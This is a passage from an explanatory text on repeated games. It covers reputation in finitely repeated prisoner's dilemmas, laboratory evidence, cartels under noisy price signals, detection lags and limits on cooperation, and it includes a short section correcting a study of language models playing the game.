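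Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In the running example, their formulas imply that racing is confined to roughly the last 6/q rounds, provided that the players do not settle on one equilibrium when another would be better for both. This is about 60 rounds for q = 10% and 600 for q = 1%. They note that these limits are loose, so racing may start much later.

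Cooperation can survive even when both players know that the rival is selfish, as long as this is not common knowledge. Suppose the doubtful player learns that the rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure that the player knows. The rival will go on imitating tit-for-tat, and the player will pretend to be fooled because this gives a higher payoff. Cooperation can also survive further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows.

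However, the kind of doubt matters. If one player suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, but both know that the first player does not, both still defect in every round. If each suspects this of the other, cooperating until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is always defecting.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this theory of reputation in the laboratory and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. Later evidence suggests that the presence of cooperative people may explain only part of that behaviour.

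### What people do when they know the last round

Dal Bó's experiment, which compared fixed and random endings, shows how much a known end matters. The 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played either exactly four rounds or games that continued after each round with a chance of 3/4, which also gives an average of four. The table shows how many of them cooperated after they had gained some experience:

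| Round | Exactly four rounds | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

In the last of four fixed rounds, students cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games (10%). They also seem to have looked ahead, since they cooperated less from the start when the end was fixed. But more than a third still cooperated in round 1, although backward induction predicts that nobody will. Cooperation fell as students played more fixed games, but showed no such decline in the random games.

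A fixed end may matter less when players can react almost at once. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, in *Time Flies*, describe an experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea in which each game lasted 60 seconds. People cooperated more when they could change their action at any moment than when they chose once a second. In a later experiment by Maria Bigoni and others, 20-second games with a fixed end produced more cooperation than games with a random end. Cheikbossian and his co-authors suggest that players in such games aren't sure how much time is left. Someone who tries to defect at the last moment may act too early and be punished, or miss the chance.

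Earlier studies disagreed on whether people learn to defect sooner. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analyses five of them and reports a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. On the scale of the running example, the easy version had a payoff of 5 for racing alone and about −1.8 for holding back alone, and the difficult version had payoffs of 8 and about −4.7.

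Embrey and colleagues found that people gradually learn to use threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the other player does too, and defects from then on. In the studies with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players behaved this way in their first game. By the last game, more than three quarters did, except in one treatment.

Learning has two opposing effects, which explains the conflicting results. Beginners often defect early, by mistake or to try it out, and then return to cooperation. These early defections disappear as players learn, so average cooperation can rise even though nobody plans to cooperate for longer. Meanwhile, the best response to a rival who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so players slowly come to plan earlier defections.

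In the easy eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. But among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier with every ten games. In the difficult four-round games, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20%.

A longer game could encourage cooperation because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable while the loss from one betrayal stays the same. They calculated the trust a player needs to prefer grim trigger to constant defection in a game of H rounds:

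(P − S)/[(H − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

In the running example, the trust needed is 1/5 for four rounds and 1/13 for eight. The experimenters chose their payoffs so that the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game needed nearly the same trust, about 40%. Students cooperated in the first round about equally often in both games, mostly between 40% and 60% of the time. The number of reasoning steps therefore seems to matter less than what players stand to gain and lose.

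Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games to see how far cooperation would unravel. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation kept declining but still survived in the early rounds after 1,000 games. In the other versions, it soon fell below 10%. When the simulated students from the easy version faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the difference came from the payoffs, not the students. The most cooperative students slowed the unravelling, but removing them from the simulation had only a limited effect.

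In these experiments, cooperation took dozens of games against different partners to unravel, so rivals who meet in only one long contest may cooperate much longer than backward induction predicts.

### Language models in a game of hidden length

Researchers have also judged AI systems against backward induction, in one case wrongly. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier study of seven language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Pairs of models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 15 rounds each, with the running example's payoffs, and could exchange messages.

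The first version of the study compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts, but that prediction didn't apply to the game the models played. The study described a game of 7 to 15 rounds whose upper limit the players knew. If that limit had been common knowledge, the prediction would have applied, as in the example of a race that cannot go beyond round 20. But the models saw only the number of the current round and nothing about when the game would end. A model that expected a good chance of further rounds could cooperate in equilibrium, so its cooperation was not evidence of faulty reasoning. We also can't infer from the result how these models would behave with a known last round.

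Most of the decline in cooperation in the recorded moves, which resembles unravelling, came from a technical error. The experimenters had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before it answers, used up this limit and returned nothing in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the software recorded each empty answer as defection. With the empty answers included, cooperation fell to 76%. Without them, it was about 95% in the first two rounds and about 90% in the last five.

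## Noisy signals that everyone sees: punishing the innocent

So far, each rival has seen exactly what the other did in the previous round. In practice, rivals often see only a result of each other's conduct, and chance also affects that result. Economists call it public monitoring when all players see the same result. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, gives the examples of a market price and a product's quality.

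When signals are noisy, players sometimes have to carry out their threats even though nobody has broken the agreement, which never happens with perfect monitoring.

### A price war without a culprit

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members choose their output in secret. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but cannot see random changes in demand, so a low price may reflect either cheating or weak demand.

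The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of the cartel's restricted output. When the price falls below it, they return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the restricted output. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The cartel survives if the added risk outweighs the added profit.

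In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. The firms know this, so they can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproduction would carry no risk and they would all overproduce. No firm gains by staying out of the war, since competitive output is its best response when the others produce competitively.

Price wars are expensive, so firms benefit from making them rarer or shorter. Green and Porter note that in the most profitable arrangement of this kind, the firms do not restrict output to the monopoly level. They accept lower profits in normal times because a less ambitious cartel needs less punishment to hold it together.

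The model fits only certain industries. Conditions must be stable, and the price must reflect the firms' conduct imperfectly. The firms can vary only their output, so they cannot punish a suspected firm alone. They must also all see the same price, because otherwise they could disagree about whether a price war has begun.

In Green and Porter's model, sudden falls in prices followed by sudden recoveries are part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had usually taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and formed again. Some concluded that regulators had little to do in such markets, since competition kept returning by itself.

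### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their conditions well. The railways had formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, before the United States had a federal antitrust law. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel's prices reflected switches between collusion and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs explained all the movements in price and quantity. Porter's estimates rejected the second explanation.

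Green and Porter give an example with roughly the values that Porter estimated. In each week of collusion, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, so collusion lasts 40 weeks on average. Each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one.

We can find such switches without knowing what caused them, and some of the railways may really have cheated. Ellison (1994) looked for the causes of the price wars and for signs of secret price cuts. The paper also compared Green and Porter's theory with Rotemberg and Saloner's, in which collusion is hardest to sustain in booms, and found some support for Green and Porter's.

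Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, re-estimated Porter's model with grain prices from Chicago and New York, which reflect the transport costs traders expected. The railways competed with ships on the Great Lakes and canals, and unusually cheap shipping helps to explain when the cartel was unstable. This fits a theory in which weak demand starts price wars. But if the railways could see the shipping rates, they could have allowed for them before treating a low price as suspicious, so false alarms may not fully explain the instability.

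### What false alarms cost

The running example shows how much the rivals lose when they no longer see each other's actions, only a public signal that is either good or bad. If both show restraint, the signal is bad with probability p, the rate of false alarms. If one of them races, that probability rises to q. The payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 are now averages, since otherwise a player could work out the rival's action from a single round's payoff.

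Let K be what a bad signal costs each player in later rounds, in today's terms. A player who races gains T − R today and raises the chance of paying K from p to q. Racing does not pay if

(q − p)K ≥ T − R.

The smallest punishment that works is therefore K = (T − R)/(q − p). Players who keep to the agreement still suffer it with probability p in every round of restraint, so their average payoff is

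R − pK = R − (T − R)p/(q − p).

This is the best the rivals can do if they always reward and punish both sides together and do not randomize between restraint and racing. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a bad signal must reduce a rival's payoff by 2/0.4 = 5. Bad signals appear in a tenth of the rounds of restraint, so the average loss is 0.5 per round, which lowers the payoff from 3 to 2.5. The table shows the results for other values of q with p held at 0.1.

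| Chance of a bad signal after a breach (q) | Necessary cost of a bad signal (K) | Average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1 | None |

At q = 0.2, a breach only doubles the chance of a bad signal. Deterring breaches then requires punishment so heavy that the rivals would do just as well racing all the time.

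The discount factor δ does not appear in the payoff formula. More patient players care more about the future, so a shorter or less likely punishment is enough to impose a loss of K on them. Since K is already in present-value terms and does not change as δ rises, patience does not reduce the loss from false alarms. Very frequent moves can increase that loss if each signal then carries less information.

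The rivals still need some patience, because permanent racing is the harshest possible punishment. At q = 0.5, it would reduce each player's payoff from 2.5 to 1 in every later round, a total loss of 1.5δ/(1 − δ) in today's terms. For this loss to reach 5, δ must be at least 5/6.5, or about 0.77, compared with 0.5 under perfect monitoring.

False alarms do more damage than missed breaches. Halving p to 0.05 while q stays at 0.5 raises the payoff from 2.5 to about 2.78, slightly more than raising q to 0.9 does. With no false alarms, the rivals could get the full 3 even if only one breach in ten produced a bad signal, provided δ was at least 0.91.

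Grim trigger is too harsh when signals are noisy. If p is 0.1 and the rivals race forever after the first bad signal, their restraint lasts ten rounds on average. Their average payoff is 2.05 at δ = 0.9 but 1.18 at δ = 0.99, because more patient players give more weight to the endless racing that will almost certainly come. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, racing for five rounds after each bad signal is enough to deter a breach, and it raises the average payoff from 2.05 to 2.46.

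Collective punishment works worse in large groups. Suppose the signal shows only whether anyone raced, and each player's choice accidentally flips 5% of the time. False alarms then occur in about 10% of rounds with two players and about 40% with ten. If the average payoffs stay at 3 for restraint, 5 for a lone racer and 1 when everyone races, the best payoff falls from 2.77 with two players to 1.59 with ten. With 13 players, restraint is no better than permanent racing.

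### When the signal shows who broke the agreement

The loss arises because both players suffer after a bad signal. Suppose instead that each player has a separate public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if that player shows restraint and 0.5 if the player races. A player with a bad signal pays the other a fine of 5. Racing gains 2 but raises the expected fine by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a player gains nothing by racing. When both show restraint, each pays and receives an average of 0.5 per round, so their average payoff stays at the full 3.

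If rivals can't exchange money, a player under suspicion can compensate the other by showing restraint for a while and letting the other race. This is less efficient than a fine, since in each such round the restrained player loses 3 and the other gains only 2. But patient rivals can make the combined loss as small as they like, for example by keeping a running account in which false alarms on the two sides largely cancel out.

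Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the folk theorem still holds with noisy public signals if the signals meet certain conditions. The main condition is that, for any two players, there are actions from which a deviation by one never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. The signals can be quite unreliable as long as they help, even slightly, to distinguish one player's deviation from the other's. The single signal in the previous example doesn't meet this condition, because a breach by either player raises the chance of a bad signal from p to q.

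Fines and punishments normally have to suit the players' discount factor, which rivals may not know exactly. A plan that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level would be safer. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) extends the folk theorem to such plans. With noisy public signals, the extension covers a special case in which each player's conduct affects a separate part of the signal, as in the example with two signals.

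Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, model two partners who each choose how much effort to put into a project without seeing the other's effort. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success gives each partner 1, failure gives nothing, and an effort of *a* costs a partner *ka*². Since the outcome is only success or failure, and both partners' efforts count equally, a failure gives no hint about which partner put in less effort.

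With k = 2.8, the partners' average payoffs are:

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing once | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best equilibrium when repeated | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Best for both | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

In the best equilibrium, the partners avoid punishing the innocent by working harder than the added chance of success is worth. Each puts in an effort of one half, which makes success certain. A failure would therefore prove that one of them had shirked, and both would then return to the low effort of the one-off game forever. Radner and colleagues proved that no equilibrium gives the partners an average payoff above 0.30 at any discount factor below 1, however close to 1. If the partners did not discount the future at all, they could reach 0.36.

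This difficulty doesn't arise when only one side's conduct is hidden, as when an owner hires a manager. The owner can reward the manager by taking a smaller share after a success and a larger one after a failure. Two partners can't do this for each other, because both need a reward after a success. Both would have to do better after a success than on average, which is impossible if their average is already the best they can achieve together.

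Some partnerships avoid the problem. If the project has more than two possible outcomes, and one partner's laziness tends to cause delays while the other's causes defects, the outcome is some evidence of who is at fault. The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues can then apply to partnerships too.

### Checking a plan one round at a time

A plan for a repeated game with noisy signals has to cover every possible history of signals, so checking it directly would never end. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reduced the task to a single round. They represent the future as a set of promises, one for each possible signal, where a promise is the average payoff each player will get from the next round on.

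1. Choose a set of average payoffs that might serve as promises.
2. Take one payoff from the set and look for actions today, and promises from the same set, that together produce it.
3. Check that no player gains by choosing a different action today, given how that would change the chances of the signals and therefore of the promises.
4. Repeat this for every payoff in the set. If all of them pass, the set is self-generating, and each payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game.

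The method works because each promise is in the set, so the players can keep it in the next round with actions and promises that have already passed the test. The same is true in every later round.

One example is the race with p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and a set with only two payoffs per player, 2.5 and 1. The payoff of 1 is easy to support, since both players race today and promise to keep racing whatever the signal. To produce 2.5, both show restraint today. After a good signal, they promise each other 2.5 again. After a bad one, they use a shared random draw that gives a 63% chance of 2.5 and a 37% chance of 1, worth about 1.94 on average.

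A player who shows restraint gets

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.94) = 2.5.

A player who races gets

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.94) = 2.5.

Racing brings no gain, so the set is self-generating. This check covers all possible histories, although it considers only one round.

The same paper gives a procedure for finding every equilibrium payoff of the kind it studies. The procedure starts with a set certain to contain them all, such as the set of all feasible payoffs, and removes any payoff that can't be supported by promises of future payoffs from that set. Some of the remaining payoffs may have relied on promises of payoffs that were just removed, so the procedure repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove.

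Abreu and colleagues also proved that the players need only extreme promises, a result known as the "bang-bang" property. In the example, these are the best promise, 2.5, and the worst, 1. The set of equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as δ rises, so the patient grim-trigger players who averaged 1.18 could do better, but only by choosing a milder plan.

### How people deal with noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond to such accidents. The 384 participants at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed. They saw the other player's final move but not whether it was intended.

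A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated in 32% of rounds in their last four games. Benefits of 4, 5 and 8 made cooperative equilibria possible, and participants cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds, respectively.

The risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation well when players see each other's intended moves, but it did less well here. Tit-for-tat becomes risk dominant over constant defection between benefits of 4 and 5, which implied that cooperation should rise most in that range, but the largest rise was between 3 and 4.

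The experimenters also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8. In the table, leniency is the share of players who kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is the share of formerly cooperative players who returned to cooperation after starting to punish.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
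| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Even a small error rate made people much more lenient. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. An error rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation, but a rate of 1/8 did. It is not clear why people were less lenient at the higher rate.

Fudenberg and colleagues inferred participants' strategies by comparing each person's moves with 20 candidate strategies. When the error rate was 1/8 and the benefit was at least 4, about 60% of participants used lenient strategies. They defected only after two or three defections in a row, after which some returned to cooperation and others defected for good.

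Leniency also raised earnings. With a benefit of 8, a player who punished only after two consecutive defections and then forgave would have earned about 29.7 points per game against the other participants, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Yet 23% of participants seem to have defected all the time, which would have given them little chance to learn how others would respond to cooperation.

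A lenient player can be exploited, since a rival can defect every second round without being punished. Few participants tried to exploit leniency, and the best exploitative strategy in the comparison would have earned only 0.2% more than the best lenient one. Noise can also protect lenient players. One version of grim trigger gives up only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. A player facing it can defect once at no risk if there are no errors, but errors make a deliberate defection dangerous, because an accidental one in the next round would end cooperation for good. With a benefit of 8, this strategy is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not when there are no errors.

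A later team replicated the experiment, according to FORRT, a research network that tracks replications. Unlike Green and Porter's firms, participants in the original experiment could see which player had apparently defected, so the conditions of the folk theorem for noisy signals were met. In an earlier experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette, which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, both players saw only a noisy number that was equally likely to be low whichever of them had defected. Tit-for-tat was impossible because the number didn't show who had defected. Players used simple trigger strategies instead, and with noisy signals they reacted only to the latest number.

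## Late or missed detection, and the limits of patience

Besides causing false alarms, imperfect observation can mean that a real breach is detected late or never. If there are no false alarms, enough patience makes up for both late and missed detection.

### Breaches that stay hidden

Suppose a breach stays hidden for L rounds, and the rival then races forever. With perfect monitoring, L is 1 because the rival sees the breach before the next round. L can be greater than 1 only if the rival can't immediately infer the breach from its own payoffs, for example because each round's results arrive late.

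The player who breaks the agreement gets T for L rounds and P from then on. In the average payoff, the first L rounds together have a weight of 1 − δ^L, and all later rounds have a weight of δ^L. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing if

R ≥ (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L P,

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, δ^L must be at least 1/2. The last column of the table gives the stricter risk-dominance threshold, which is based on a 50:50 belief about the rival's plan. This threshold also rises with L, because a player who holds back alone gets 0 for L rounds instead of one.

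| Rounds before the rival notices (L) | Lowest δ for restraint | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The time until detection matters, not the number of rounds. If the rivals move twice as often but detection still takes a year, L doubles. But each round is half as long, so players discount the next one less, and δ^L stays the same.

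### Breaches that may go unnoticed

Now suppose that the rival notices each round of cheating with probability m, and then races forever from the next round. A player who races once gains T − R today. With probability m, the player also loses R − P in every later round, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) in today's terms. Racing does not pay if

m ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

A player who plans to keep racing until the rival notices faces the same condition, since the gain and the risk are the same in each round. In the running example, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the detection rate m must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 11% at δ = 0.9 and about 1% at δ = 0.99.

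With a detection rate of 11%, cheating goes on for nine rounds on average. Yet at the same δ of 0.9, restraint survives a fixed detection lag of at most six rounds. Random detection deters better than a fixed lag of the same average length because the cheater may be caught early, when the punishment is discounted least.

### When faster reactions hurt

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that faster reactions can make cooperation harder when signals are noisy, although these formulas suggest that rivals should learn of each other's conduct, and respond to it, as fast as possible. The paper separates three changes that might help: a lower interest rate, a shorter period of commitment to each action, and a shorter delay before players receive reports. All three have the same effect under perfect monitoring, but not when signals are noisy.

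This is because a short interval contains little information. The harm this does depends on whether the news is good or bad. Suppose the rivals in the running example can change course only at regular reviews and are as patient as they need to be. Good news, such as a shared research result, arrives once a month on average if both show restraint, but only once every five months if one races. The strongest sign of a breach is then an interval with no news.

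With reviews every three months, an interval passes without news 5% of the time under restraint and 55% of the time after a breach. By the formula for false alarms, each rival can then get an average payoff of 2.8. With monthly reviews, no news arrives 37% of the time even if both show restraint, and the best average payoff drops to about 1.4. If the rivals review more often than about every 26 days, restraint is no better than permanent racing. Most days bring no news whatever the rivals do, so punishing each day without news would mean punishing almost all the time.

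Rivals can sustain restraint more easily when they watch for bad news, such as accidents that become more likely after a breach. Suppose an accident happens on average once every five months under restraint and once a month if one rival races. With daily reviews, an accident is rare on any given day but still five times as likely after a breach, and the rivals can get an average payoff of about 2.5. With monthly reviews, they can overlook a single accident and punish only after two or more in the same month, which raises the average to about 2.86.

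### Reports that arrive in batches

Delaying reports can help sustain cooperation even if players can still change course in every round. The public signal from the previous section is bad with probability 0.1 under restraint and 0.5 after a breach. The players now receive these signals in reports that each cover several rounds, and they punish only if every signal in a report is bad.

With two rounds per report, both signals are bad 1% of the time if both players show restraint, and 5% of the time if one of them races in one of the two rounds. The punishment must reduce the violator's payoff by about 2/0.04 = 50 to deter a breach that gains 2. Innocent players suffer it after one report in a hundred, so they lose 0.5 per report, or 0.25 per round, which is half what they lose with a report every round.

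The saving arises because one threat deters breaches in both rounds. This works only if the players don't know the first round's signal when they play the second. If they learned after the first round that its signal was good, either could race in the second round at no risk.

| Rounds per report | Necessary cost of the punishment | Average payoff | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
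| 2 | about 50 | 2.75 | 0.97 |
| 3 | about 500 | 2.83 | 0.996 |
| 5 | about 50,000 | 2.9 | 0.99996 |

Pearce and his co-authors showed that payoffs in such arrangements can approach those of full cooperation as the reports cover more rounds. The last column shows how much patience this takes. Rivals with an ordinary discount factor can achieve only the first step or two.

Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, found a similar benefit when each signal arrives separately after a random delay. In their model, a firm secretly chooses high or low effort, and each period a new customer decides whether to buy. If the firm is patient enough, the payoff it loses to false alarms is proportional to 1/(1 + E), where E is the expected discounted wait until the first report of any kind.

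A fixed delay of one period cuts a very patient firm's loss to half. If the delay is instead equally likely to be zero or two periods, the average is still one, but the loss falls only to 57%. Variable delays leave a larger loss because they shorten the expected wait for the first report.

### Cartels that adjust too quickly

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, applies this reasoning to two firms that sell the same product and choose their output in secret, as in Green and Porter's cartel. The market price depends on total output and on random changes that arrive continuously, without sudden events. The firms can adjust their output at regular intervals, and the gains from collusion vanish as those intervals shrink towards zero.

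Suppose the firms cut an already short interval to a quarter of its length. A firm that overproduces for one interval now gains a quarter as much, so deterring it takes only a quarter of the earlier increase in the risk of a price war. But the average price over the shorter interval is twice as noisy, so even with this smaller deterrent, the chance of a false alarm per interval falls only by about half. With four times as many intervals in a year, price wars start about twice as often. If the firms keep shortening the interval, price wars eventually cancel out the entire gain from collusion.

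In a numerical example with an interest rate of 10% a year, perfect collusion would raise each firm's profit by 12.5%. If the firms adjust output 100 times a year, collusion can raise it by at most 1.5%. Very rare adjustments also limit the gain, because a firm can then profit from cheating for a long time before the others can respond, so collusion works best at a frequency somewhere in between.

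If the firms judged each other only once a quarter, by the average price, they would still have reasons to overproduce during the quarter. If prices were high early on, each firm would know that a price war had become unlikely and would start to overproduce. If prices were low, each firm would leave it partly to the other to cut output and bring the average back up.

Rewarding one firm at the other's expense doesn't help either, because the price doesn't show who overproduced. For example, the firms could take turns as the only producer, and extend the producer's turn if a low price suggests that the idle firm is secretly selling. But the producer would then want to overproduce to lower the price and prolong its turn. If the producer is already working at full capacity, it can't do this, and the firms can collude fully, provided they can pay each other money.

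The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem. Its members first agreed on a target price and watched the market, but this failed. European executives blamed the American firm ADM for low prices, and ADM, which was in fact overproducing, replied that many companies could be blamed. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month. A company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The members now knew who had cheated, and they judged each other on one month of data at a time. Even the railway cartel that inspired Green and Porter's model collected figures on its members' market shares.

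The laboratory evidence for an ideal reaction speed is weak. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 participants at Tilburg University choose between low and high output while seeing only a noisy price. Depending on the session, participants could change their output every period, every second period or every third. With the payoffs used, collusion was an equilibrium only when they could change it every second period.

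Cooperation averaged 25%, 25% and 21% across the three speeds, and the differences were not statistically significant. Over seven repeated games, cooperation declined at the fast and slow speeds but not at the middle one. In the last two games it was highest at the middle speed, though not significantly higher than at the fast one. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, where players saw each other's actions, faster reactions clearly raised cooperation.

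### How much information patience can replace

A general limit on what patience can do comes from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. They proved that in any equilibrium with noisy signals, and for any way of deviating from it,

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

In the previous section's arrangement with an average payoff of 2.5 at δ = 0.9, the players show restraint in 75% of rounds and race in the other 25%, with rounds weighted by discounting.

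- The deviation gain is what a player would gain per round, on average, before anyone responds. Racing whenever the plan calls for restraint gains 2 in 75% of rounds, or 1.5 on average.
- Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signals. For each possible signal, take the change in its probability, square it and divide by its normal probability, then add up the results. In rounds of restraint this gives 0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9 = 1.78. In the other rounds the player races anyway, so the average is 1.33.
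- The payoff variance describes how much a player's payoff varies from round to round when everyone follows the plan. With 3 in 75% of rounds and 1 in 25%, it is 0.75.

The right-hand side is √(9 × 1.33 × 0.75) = 3, twice the gain of 1.5. It drops to 1.5 when δ is about 0.69, so no plan with this mix of rounds can work if δ is lower. This particular arrangement needs a δ of at least 0.77.

Only later payoffs can deter a breach, and they do so only if they differ after good and bad signals, so deterrence requires payoffs to vary. When signals are nearly perfect, payoffs hardly need to vary, because a threat that players almost never carry out is enough.

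The inequality is most useful when signals are weak. Suppose each player has a separate signal that is bad with probability 10% under restraint and 11% after a breach. Detectability in a round of restraint is then about 0.0011. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 5, their variance can't exceed 6.25. At δ = 0.9, the inequality implies that a player shows restraint in at most about 6% of rounds, whatever strategies the players use. It rules out full restraint until δ reaches about 0.993.

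This limit holds whether players see the same signals or different ones, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and advises each player. Earlier limits grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), but this one grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). A plan can strongly deter a breach in one round by making later play depend heavily on that round, but later play then depends less on the other rounds, which weakens deterrence there. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore measure average deterrence over the whole game.

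They also proved a partial converse. When signals are public, each player has a separate one, and no signal is too rare, players can reach almost any outcome that is better for all of them than a stage-game equilibrium, provided detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ. The inequality is therefore tight up to a constant factor when players are very patient and signals are very weak.

That factor can be large. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, getting within 10% of full cooperation requires detectability to be at least about twice 1 − δ, while their proof that cooperation is possible requires it to be about 340 times 1 − δ. Between these values, neither result settles whether such cooperation is possible.

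When players move ever more often, detectability and 1 − δ shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays roughly constant. The loss of information then offsets the gain in patience, and whether cooperation can be sustained depends on details such as whether news is good or bad and whether signals show who cheated.

### Large groups need more information

The same trade-off explains why cooperation is hard in large groups even when their members are patient. *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) assumes that each player's action has a slightly random result and that the public signals depend only on these results. The signals' channel capacity is the most information they can carry about all the results together. Cooperation is impossible if this capacity, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than 1 − δ.

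A single yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, however many people it covers. In a group of 1,000, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per person, so cooperation cannot be sustained unless 1 − δ is also very small.

With random inspections, a larger group needs more checks. If inspectors check M of N members each round and see their actions accurately, they detect a breach with probability M/N. At δ = 0.9, the formula for missed breaches requires them to check 11% of members, assuming a detected cheat can be held to a payoff of 1 from then on. That is 11 people in a group of 100 and about 110 in a group of 1,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that such inspections can sustain cooperation if M/N is large compared with (1 − δ) log N, which is close to the minimum that any kind of monitoring needs.

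Collective punishments such as price wars require far more patience, and 1 − δ has to shrink almost exponentially as the group grows. Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers, relies on individual penalties instead. It monitors each producer's sales, searches the premises of rule-breakers, impounds their syrup and can ultimately seize their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that fear of a price war makes these producers comply.

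### Waiting until everyone has the news

Late information causes a further problem if it reaches the players at different times. A player who punishes a breach at once may be responding to something the others haven't seen yet, and the others may mistake the punishment for a new breach. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that players can avoid this by waiting before they respond.

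Suppose every signal arrives at most three rounds late. The players divide the game into four threads. Rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on form the first, rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on form the second, and the remaining rounds form the other two in the same way. In each round, players respond only to earlier rounds of the same thread. Those rounds took place at least four rounds ago, so everyone has received their signals, and each thread works like an ordinary repeated game without lags.

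The drawback is that the next round of a thread is four rounds away, so the thread's discount factor is δ⁴. In the running example, δ must be at least 0.84, the same threshold as when a breach stays hidden for four rounds. The signals also need dates so that players can assign them to the right thread. Fudenberg and his co-authors give the example of two distant friends who post each other gifts, with the postmark as the date.

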